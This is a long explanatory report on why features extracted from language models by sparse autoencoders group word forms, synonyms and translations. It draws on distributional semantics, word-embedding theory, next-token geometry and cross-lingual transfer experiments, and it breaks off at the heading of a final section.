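# Why features extracted from language models group word forms, synonyms and translations

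## What is extracted from a language model, and the word groups that appear

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Training on text, not a designer, determines what those numbers represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks compute, break the numbers into simpler linear parts and try to name each one. Many of these parts correspond to groups of related words. One responds to "bridge" in several languages. Another is associated with "have", "has" and "had", as well as the Greek έχουν and the Dutch *hebben*.

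A feature could group related words for more than one reason. The model may have a single concept behind them all. But related words also appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, and the method used to extract features has its own biases, so either of these could also produce the group. Telling these explanations apart requires some technical tools.

### Tokens, vectors and directions

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary can have separate entries for "dog", "dog" with a space in front and "Dog", with nothing to mark them as related. Each token enters the model as its embedding vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The model then carries one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, so by the middle layers, the vector at "bank"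 also contains information about the words before it and can differ between a river bank and a savings bank.

At the end, the model compares the last state of that vector with an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Write $x$ for the final state, $\mathrm{LN}$ for a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$. The score of that token, its logit, is

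$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$$

and the tokens with the highest logits are the likeliest to come next. One consequence will matter a good deal later. If "dog" and "Dog" have nearly the same unembedding vector, then any state that scores one of them highly scores the other highly too, whatever the model is doing at the time.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic base their search for directions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The further the state reaches along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using the huge number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a high-dimensional space. If so, single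 coordinates cannot isolate a concept, because each one mixes many. The researchers found the theory useful in practice but acknowledged that it had not been tested much.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

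$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

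$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, proportional to how strongly it is active and weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because otherwise training could reduce it to almost nothing by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Other SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes both variants.

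Any word families the SAE produces are a by-product of reconstructing activations using few active features. The formula has no terms for words, meanings or languages, and the SAE gets no dictionary or translations.

Each feature in this scheme has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector determines what an active feature adds to the rebuilt state. People usually use "a feature's direction" to mean the decoder vector, which can point in a different direction from the encoder vector.

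Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were inactive over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

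Singular value decomposition is an older and simpler tool that writes any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The method produces no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. It ranks them by strength and does not require that only a few be active at once.

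### Two readings of one component

After a method produces a direction, someone has to work out what it is about. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* divides the ways of doing this into input-based and output-based approaches, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example of each.

The input-based method, MaxAct, runs the model over a large corpus and collects the passages that activate the feature most. A researcher, or often another language model, then looks for what those passages share. This takes a lot of compute, and the results depend on the corpus. If the corpus contains nothing on the feature's subject, the feature seems never to activate.

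The output-based method, VocabProj, needs no text and takes a single matrix multiplication. It treats the component's direction $d$ as if it were the model's final state, computes the dot product $u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(d)$ for every token in the vocabulary, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Interpretability researchers also call this the logit lens. It is weaker for directions from early layers, because the many layers that follow may transform them before they reach the output. A related method, TokenChange, takes more compute. It amplifies the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores rise.

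The token lists carry some information about which inputs activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and built prompts from the features' output-side tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features from residual-stream SAEs, but only about 9% of those from MLP-layer SAEs.

Still, the two descriptions often disagree. In one of their examples, a feature is active on sentences about competition in finance and business, but the tokens it promotes are about war. Together, the descriptions suggest that the feature supplies "war" in phrases like "trade war" or "bidding war"; either one alone would be misleading. The team compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 and judged them similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described complementary aspects of the feature.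 For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% the team found no clear relation.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated agent to describe what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then classify how the two relate. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had input and output meanings that were not equivalent. For example, one feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The earlier study found similar meanings in 41% of features, while this one found equivalent meanings in 29%. I would not read a trend into the difference, since the studies define their categories differently, but in both, input and output meanings match in fewer than half of the features.

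A feature's depth in the model accounts for part of this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear among the top 20 tokens of its output-side list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the tokens on that list. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. In between, both scores were low. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

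Two features from that study show why this matters for word groups. The top five tokens for one, in layer 8, are all forms of "primary" that differ in capitalisation or in having a leading space. The top tokens for the other, in layer 22, include "hair", "Hair" and "hairs". Both groups consist of a word and its variants, but the "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, while the "hair" feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. When they amplified the "primary" feature strongly, it wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

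### The groups themselves

The best-known examples of grouping across languages come from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues reported in May 2024 that many of its features were multilingual and that some also responded to images, even though the sparse autoencoders were trained only on activations from text.

Their main example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, after removing any English in parentheses. They printed examples in Chinese (金門大橋), Japanese (ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ), Korean (금문교), Russian (мост золотые ворота), Vietnamese (Cầu Cổng Vàng) and Greek (γέφυρα Γκόλντεν Γκέιτ). In each, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. Shared spelling cannot explain the grouping, because some of those names translate the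 English and others, like the Japanese and the Greek for "Golden Gate", spell out its sound in another script.

A famous landmark is an easy case, though, since a proper name has one referent everywhere. The common noun is more telling, and the paper has that too. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were these, in order:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge feature;
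2. a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, with the Russian мосту as the sample;
3. a feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate";
4. a feature for the word "bridge" inside the names of particular bridges, again across languages, as in the German *Königin-Luise-Brücke*;
5. a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

A single token can belong to several groups, some narrow and some wide. The sample for the second feature is also an inflected form (the base form is мост), and an inflected translation belongs to two of the families.

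Within English, another feature is active on "be" after "want", "wants" or "wanted", as in "He wants to be a doctor" and "he wanted to be a hero". A sadness feature is active on words that share no stem, including "sorrow", "crying", "sad" and "mourning". Given a sentence about the feelings of a man who wants to be alone, the model completed it with "sad" rather than "happy". Ablation, which means setting a feature to zero during a run, showed that the sadness feature was one of the two that had the largest effect on this completion.

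The sample passages come from the 20 inputs that activate each feature most, where the groups look tidiest. At weaker activations, the Golden Gate feature also responds to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. The researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description. They offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check, which is a good one for a single feature but doesn't show how common such features are. Not every feature responds across languages, since Deng and colleagues found some in Gemma 2 that are strongly active in one language and hardly active in others.

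Those examples all come from the input side. Output-side lists from Gemma 2 2B look similar at first but are messier. The table shows tokens from the top-20 lists that Arad and colleagues printed for four features, sorted into columns for this report.

| Feature | Forms of one word | Near-synonyms | Translations | Partners in set phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, no. 6824 | have, has, had, HAVE | – | έχουν, έχει, hebben, heeft, hanno, telah | been |
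| Layer 17, no. 15607 | long, Long, LONG, longer | lasting | longue, panjang | term |
| Layer 18, no. 6820 | contact, CONTACT, contacts | – | Kontakt, kontak, contacto | lenses |
| Layer 20, no. 448 | mission, missions, MISSION | – | missão, misi | statement, Impossible, Viejo |

The last column contains words that occur with the head word in common phrases but don't share its meaning. "Lenses" is there because of "contact lenses", and "Viejo" presumably comes from Mission Viejo, a city in California. The mission list even contains the Spanish *imposible*, a translation of the phrase partner "impossible". When Arad and colleagues amplified these four features, the model's output filled up with the partners "been", "term", "lenses" and "statement", and the head words did not appear. This is unexpected, because these features are among the few that score high on both measures.

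A group can also be smaller than its description implies. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a method for generating explanations directly from a feature's direction, includes a feature whose most activated token is always "forever". Neuronpedia, a public website of feature data, labels this feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", which sounds like a group of synonyms. Another feature in the same study responds to otherwise unrelated words that begin with "gu", such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume".

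### Three kinds of group and three possible sources

This report distinguishes three kinds of relation between words. Form variants are tokens of one lexeme (a dictionary word with all its inflections), such as "want", "wants" and "wanted", or "Contact" and "CONTACT". Synonyms and near-synonyms are different words of one language with much the same meaning, like "sorrow" and "sadness". Translation equivalents are words of different languages that mean the same in context, like "bridge" and мост. Phrase partners and shared letter strings fall outside all three, and a list that includes them is weaker evidence of a common meaning than it looks.

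The reason for the division is that the kinds are not equally surprising. Form variants usually share letters and turn up in the same sort of English sentence. Synonyms lose the letters but keep the sentences. "Bridge" and мост have neither in common, and most texts that contain one do not contain the other, so something has to connect two bodies of text that barely touch. (*Kontakt* and "contact" are an easier pair, and a list of translations made up of such lookalikes proves less than one with Greek or Chinese in it.)

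Any kind of group could come from any of three sources. The first is the text. If two words appear in similar surroundings, a method that only counts words could group them without a neural network. The second is the model, which may map different words onto a common internal state because that helps it predict, and may do so in some layers but not others. The third is the decomposition method, which may produce broad or narrow groups from the same activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of three dictionaries corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, although the model was the same for all three. Researchers call this feature splitting.

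One can in principle separate the sources by holding two of them fixed and changing the third, but they tend to change together. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that this depended closely on how often the training text mentioned each one. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of its own feature.

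That looks like an effect of text statistics. The SAEs were trained on a text mixture very similar to the model's, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because the model had rarely seen it in training or because the SAE had. In at least one case, the cause was clearly not a gap in the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

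## How training on text gives related words similar vectors

Counting which words appear near which others is enough to give related words similar vectors, and the idea behind this goes back to linguists of the 1950s. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the arrangements of other words in which it occurs. He argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions tend to differ. His main example is "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which occur in almost the same places as more English sentences are collected. The exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both words, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a grander title. "Lawyer" occurs in some of the same places, but rarely in sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris called words synonyms when their environments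 were almost identical, and otherwise used the difference in environments as a rough measure of the difference in meaning.

Harris's account also covers word forms. "Knife" and "knive-", the stem of "knives", appear in nearly the same environments, except that the plural ending always follows "knive-" and never follows "knife". Harris used the term "complementary alternants" for pairs like this, in which a single feature of the surroundings determines which form appears.

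Textbooks usually introduce the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings with a slogan from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) finds that Firth and Zellig Harris had quite different theories. For Firth, a word's company included the speakers, the objects around them and the social situation, while Harris considered only the surrounding words. Harris also accepted that words can share surroundings without sharing a meaning. For example, "pole" and "Pole" can both follow "bumped into a", but one is a post and the other is a person from Poland.

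A model trained only on text gets Harris's kind of context but not Firth's. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) argues that distributions must be sufficient for reasonably human-like use of language, since such a model receives only sequences of symbols. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) makes the stronger claim that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. Explaining the word groups requires only the correlation that Harris described.

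Words can be related by distribution in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Linguists call the relation syntagmatic when the words occur next to each other, as "contact" and "lenses" do, and paradigmatic when the words can replace each other. Synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are paradigmatically related. They rarely occur next to each other, but they have the same neighbours. The phrase partners in the token lists from Gemma 2, such as "statement" beside "mission", are syntagmatically related.

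### From a table of counts to vectors

Word2vec, a program from 2013, popularized representing words as vectors learned from text. Its main training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, collects pairs $(w, c)$ of a word and a nearby context word from a corpus. It gives each word a vector $\vec w$ and each context word a vector $\vec c$, and trains them so that the dot product $\vec w \cdot \vec c$ is large for pairs from the corpus and small for $k$ randomly drawn pairs.

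Nothing in that procedure mentions a table of counts. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that there is one behind it all the same. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times a pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the counts of its members, and $|D|$ for the number of all pairs. The part of the training objective that depends on one particular pair is

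$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)\;+\;k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-\vec w\cdot\vec c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term rewards a large dot product, in proportion to how often the pair really occurs. The other term penalises it, in proportion to how often the pair would occur by chance. Setting the derivative with respect to $\vec w\cdot\vec c$ to zero gives the balance point:

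$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the pair. It is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. If they occur together twenty times as often as that, it is $\log 20$, about 3. So word2vec approximately factors a huge table of PMI values into two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors.

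If synonyms $a$ and $b$ have the same PMI with every context word, then $(\vec a-\vec b)\cdot\vec c=0$ for every context vector $\vec c$. If the context vectors span the space, it follows that $\vec a=\vec b$.

The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its ideal value independently of the others, and in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that it ended up between 6% and 39% away from the best possible value of its objective, depending on the settings. They also said they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words similar vectors. But their experiments showed more directly that counting and linear algebra are enough to capture similarity between words of one language. They built a modified PMI table by counting and applied singular value decomposition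 to it, and the resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity, although they did worse on analogies.

### Where the straight lines come from

Analogies depend on the differences between word vectors, as well as on how close the vectors are. In the standard example, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is near the vector for "queen", so the difference between the male and female words is roughly the same in both pairs. Recent theoretical work helps explain this pattern.

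*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's objective with a close approximation that can be solved exactly. The solution uses only corpus statistics to describe how the vectors change during training and what they become. The final vectors consist of the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) in a normalised table of word co-occurrences, each scaled by the square root of its strength. Adding dimensions to the vectors adds weaker and finer patterns.

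Korchinski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the parallel steps with a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. The attributes of two words determine how often they occur together. If each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence rate by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are, then taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each attribute adds a fixed contribution to a word's row in the table. Changing one attribute therefore shifts the row by the same amount for every word, which makes the step from "king" to "queen" parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

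The model also explains why the analogy survives when researchers delete every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen" and of "man" with "woman". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same robustness in the names of months. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The team proved that a word-vector model trained on counts with this symmetry must arrange the months in a circle. To a first approximation, a month at angle $\theta$ on the calendar gets the coordinates $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, plus smaller waves of higher frequency. They found the circle both in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. It remained after they removed every sentence that mentions two months, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions.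 Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words appear, so "January" and "February" can get similar vectors through those words without ever appearing in the same sentence.

This is promising for translations, which also seldom meet. But all the words that connect January to February are in the same language.

### The same argument for next-token prediction

A modern language model doesn't count pairs of words. It computes a state from the whole preceding context and scores each token against that state. Write $h(c)$ for the final state after context $c$, already rescaled by layer normalisation, and $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$. The model turns its scores into probabilities with the formula

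$$p(t\mid c)=\frac{e^{\,u_t\cdot h(c)}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s\cdot h(c)}}$$

The sum at the bottom is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two tokens $a$ and $b$:

$$\log p(a\mid c)-\log p(b\mid c)=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h(c)$$

(Some models add a fixed offset to each token's score. In that case a constant appears on the right, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.)

Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ are perfect synonyms, so that the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every context. If one is ten times as common as the other, the left side is always $\log 10$, about 2.3. Subtracting the equation for one context $c'$ from that for another context $c$ gives

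$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot\bigl(h(c)-h(c')\bigr)=0$$

The difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors is at right angles to every change in the model's state, so the gap between their scores stays the same whatever the model reads. The two tokens act as one token whose probability is split between two spellings in a fixed ratio. If the states vary in every direction, the vectors must be identical, apart from a fixed offset for frequency. Otherwise, the vectors can still differ in directions in which the states never vary. Such a difference can be left over from the random numbers at the start of training, so comparing the raw unembedding vectors can make synonyms look less alike than they are in use.

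Real pairs are never perfect, but the equation has a version for degrees. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the states over ordinary text, which records how much they vary in each direction. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\left[\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{p(b\mid c)}\right]=(u_a-u_b)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(u_a-u_b)$$

The left side measures how much the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities varies across contexts. The right side is a squared distance between their vectors that weights each direction by how much the states vary along it. Two tokens are close by this measure exactly when their relative probability seldom changes much from one context to another.

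Training gets there gradually. After each prediction, the adjustment to the vector of token $t$ is proportional to

$$\bigl(\mathbf 1[t=y]-p(t\mid c)\bigr)\,h(c)$$

where $y$ is the token that actually came next and the bracketed symbol is 1 if $t$ is that token and 0 otherwise. This pulls the correct token's vector towards the current state and pushes all the others away from it. Tokens that follow similar contexts accumulate similar pulls. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed this process through the public training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They fitted simple classifiers to the unembedding vectors to see whether these distinguished 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, with controls for the tokens' frequency and length. The categories became readable in a narrow window between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

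The log-ratio depends on both the vectors and the state, which develop at different rates during training. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a checkpoint of Pythia-1B from early in training gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When He and colleagues kept its state but swapped in the unembedding vectors from the end of training, "are" became more probable. The early state already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the vectors for "is" and "are" had not yet changed enough for that information to make "are" more probable. A model's states can therefore contain a distinction that its early output doesn't show.

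Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study the word vectors produced by very long training. They describe the corpus by a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. Under their assumptions, the directions of the word vectors converge to a form given by the singular value decomposition of the centred table. Two words with identical rows get the same direction, even if one follows those contexts far more often than the other.

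The researchers' toy corpus has sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …". The strongest component of its table separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A small transformer trained on the same sentences learned these distinctions in the same order, separating plants from animals by the twentieth pass through the data and finer classes later. On a corpus of simple children's stories, single components made little sense to a human reader, but combining the signs of the five to seven strongest gave recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Most of the groups from the small corpora were grammatical, which the researchers attributed to short contexts and limited samples. The vectors of GPT-2, a full-sized model from 2019, gave groups with richer meanings.

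The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but real models have far fewer. It also assumes that each context has its own vector, which can take any value, but a real model computes all its states with the same weights. The experiments suggest that these assumptions do little harm for words of a single language, but the second assumption matters a great deal across languages.

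### Why opposites and category members end up together

The distance formula compares how tokens are used, and opposites are used in very similar ways. "Hot" and "cold" both follow "The soup was too", both modify "water" and "weather", and neither follows "She decided to". "Hot" is more likely in a sentence about a furnace and "cold" in one about a glacier, but in many sentences their probabilities are close. To use invented numbers, the log-ratio of "hot" to "cold" might stay between −3 and +3 in most contexts, while the log-ratio of "hot" to "of" ranges from −12 to +12. The formula would then put "hot" much nearer to "cold" than to "of".

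Much of this similarity comes from grammar. Levy and Goldberg note that all English verbs have a strong negative association with a preceding article such as "the", and that past-tense verbs rarely follow "be" or a modal verb such as "must". Even two verbs with unrelated meanings are excluded from thousands of the same contexts.

Within a part of speech, shared topic has the same effect at a finer scale. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) measures how co-occurrence relates to distance in WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words in a tree of kinds and sub-kinds. On average, words close together in the tree occur together more often than they would by chance, and the excess drops quickly towards zero as the distance grows. "Dog" and "cat" are close in the tree, as are "Monday" and "Tuesday", though neither pair are synonyms.

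Finding "hot", "cold" and "warm" at the top of a component's token list is therefore evidence that these words can fill the same slots, but not that they share a meaning. The list could reflect a concept of temperature, or a slot for adjectives that often follow "too" in sentences about food. Similar vectors are compatible with both explanations.

### Translations: a concept part plus a language part

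By Harris's rule, two elements that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes, which would separate "dog" from its French translation, *chien*. Harris had a single language in mind, but the table that Zhao and Thrampoulidis use gives a similar result. If French words never follow English contexts and English words never follow French ones, the table splits into two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. "Dog" and *chien* then share no contexts, and their vectors are no more alike than those of "dog" and *fromage* (cheese).

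The log-ratio offers a way out. In ordinary English, "dog" is far more probable than *chien* whatever the sentence is about, and in French the reverse holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-ratio of "dog" to *chien* is always +8 in an English context and always −8 in a French one. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, that makes the right language's word some 3,000 times as likely as the other. Suppose that the same is true of "cat" and *chat*. (A real model would be less tidy here, because "chat" is also an English word and may well be the same token.) Then in every context,

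$$(u_{\text{dog}}-u_{\text{chien}})\cdot h(c)=(u_{\text{cat}}-u_{\text{chat}})\cdot h(c)=\pm 8$$

The two differences have the same dot product with every state, so they are equal as far as the model's predictions are concerned. One fixed step leads from a French word to its English translation, for every pair that behaves like this. The simplest vectors that do it consist of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

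$$u_{\text{dog}}=v_{\text{DOG}}+4e,\qquad u_{\text{chien}}=v_{\text{DOG}}-4e$$

$$u_{\text{cat}}=v_{\text{CAT}}+4e,\qquad u_{\text{chat}}=v_{\text{CAT}}-4e$$

Here $e$ is a direction of length 1 that represents only language. The state has a component along $e$ of +1 in English text and −1 in French text, and the concept vectors $v$ have no component along $e$. In an English context, the English word gains 4 and the French word loses 4, which gives the difference of 8.

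This is the structure of the "king" and "queen" analogy, with language in place of gender. It also fits Harris's complementary alternants, since one feature of the context determines whether "dog" or *chien* appears, just as the plural ending determines whether "knife" or "knive-" appears. Word forms have a similar regularity. *All or None* (2024) shows mathematically that parallel differences, such as those from "lucky" to "luckiest" and from "easy" to "easiest", imply symmetries in a model's next-token probabilities.

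The derivation has a weak point, which is the assumption that the log-ratio is constant. A corpus in which French words hardly ever appear in English contexts shows only that *chien* is very unlikely there. Whether it is 3,000 times or 300,000 times less likely than "dog" makes almost no difference to how well the model predicts. So a model could also keep its languages apart. Let it use one set of dimensions for what English sentences are about, another set for French, and $e$ as before:

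$$u_{\text{dog}}=(v_{\text{DOG}},\,0)+4e,\qquad u_{\text{chien}}=(0,\,v_{\text{DOG}})-4e$$

The French dimensions of the state are zero in English text, and the English dimensions are zero in French text. This model ranks English words in English contexts, and French words in French contexts, exactly as the previous one does. But "dog" and *chien* now have no concept part in common, and their log-ratio in English is 8 plus whatever the context contributes to "dog", perhaps +13 in a sentence about kennels and +3 in one about tax.

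Harris argued in 1954 that distributional structure exists in a language. He treated whether it also exists in the speakers as a separate factual question that needed outside evidence, such as association tests or the new forms that people coin. Similarly, a model might not use a match between the statistics of two languages, even if the match is perfect.

### What could make a model share its states

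Saving space is one reason. Collect the scores that a good model of English would give into a table $A$, with words as rows and contexts as columns, and suppose that French requires the same table. If $A$ has rank $r$, then vectors with $r$ dimensions are enough to produce it. The shared and the separate arrangement correspond to these two tables for the languages together:

$$\begin{pmatrix}A+4&A-4\\A-4&A+4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}A+4&-4\\-4&A+4\end{pmatrix}$$

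The rows are English words above French words, and the columns are English contexts beside French contexts. The table on the left, where the languages share dimensions, has a rank of at most $r+1$, while the one on the right, where they are separate, can need $2r+1$. With $r=500$, that is 501 dimensions against 1,001, and every further language adds another 500 to the separate arrangement but only about one to the shared one. The shared arrangement leaks some probability to the wrong language, but with these numbers it amounts to about one token in 3,000. A model that is short of dimensions should therefore learn the shared arrangement.

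No two languages have exactly the same table. French uses *savoir* and *connaître* where English has only "know", and word order differs. The saving applies to the part that matches, so we would expect languages with similar structure to share more.

Related words also get similar vectors because the model reuses its weights. Each layer applies the same weights to every text, so weights trained to work out who did what in an English sentence can also be used for French, provided that French sentences reach the layer in a similar form. Training would then favour bringing them into that form. The theory leaves out this constraint when it lets each context's vector vary freely.

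Tokens that French and English share can start the process. Numerals, punctuation, names and words such as "restaurant" have the same embedding vector in both languages, which makes the states around them more similar across the two languages.

Finally, corpora contain mixed-language text, such as dictionaries, subtitles, language lessons, translated pages, and sentences that switch languages partway through (code-switching). After "The French word for dog is", the context is English but the correct next word is *chien*. The loss then depends heavily on the probability the model gives *chien* in an English context, and that probability depends on the concept. If the two languages share concept dimensions, the model only has to change the language component, rather than map the concept from one set of dimensions to another.

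### Experiments that take these causes away

Around 2020, researchers tested several of these causes on models related to BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The multilingual version learned from Wikipedia in about a hundred languages without being explicitly trained to match them. After further training on a task in English, it could often do the same task in other languages.

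K, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, shifted every character of an English corpus to a different code. This produced an artificial language with English grammar but no tokens in common with any real language. Transfer from this "fake English" to Spanish, Hindi and Russian was almost as good as transfer from real English. The depth of the network, by contrast, had a large effect on transfer.

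In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020) also obtained transfer without a common vocabulary, even with text from very different domains. Transfer required only some shared parameters in the upper layers. BERT models trained separately on different languages also ended up with states that can be aligned quite well afterwards. Because those models shared no parameters, the similarity must come from the languages themselves, and models seem to learn and use it during joint training.

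Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, used very small models and an artificial copy of English to vary one condition at a time. Models became more multilingual when their capacity was limited, as the number of dimensions would suggest, and when the two languages shared the vectors that mark word positions and special symbols. BERT's practice of sometimes replacing the hidden word with a random one during training also helped. Word order and the similarity of the two corpora made a difference too.

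All three studies concern models trained to fill in missing words, and two of them judge alignment largely by how well a task transfers, which is only indirect evidence about vectors. More recent work on models that predict the next token gives shared vocabulary a larger role. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models on several language pairs, controlling how many tokens the languages shared and whether those tokens had the same meaning in both. Overlap of any kind led to embedding spaces that captured relations of meaning across the languages, and this effect was much weaker with separate vocabularies. Models with overlap also did better on tests of transfer. Even words that look alike but differ in meaning helped, which suggests that a shared token is useful mainly because it links the two languages.

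These results can be reconciled with the older ones, because some alignment can appear without a shared vocabulary and a shared vocabulary can still strengthen it. The studies differ in architecture, training objective and what they measure, so the exact size of the effect remains unclear.

*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training corpora already contain code-switching, or text that mixes languages, and distinguished several types with different effects on transfer. Adding large amounts of synthetic code-switched text improved both benchmark results and the alignment of representations. This shows that mixed text can align languages' representations, but not that it is required. The fake-English experiments suggest it isn't, because no one writes in fake English and so the corpus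 contained no translations into it.

English training text doesn't seem to be necessary for a model to develop middle layers shared across languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) found such layers in a small model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*).

### Are translations neighbours in the embedding table?

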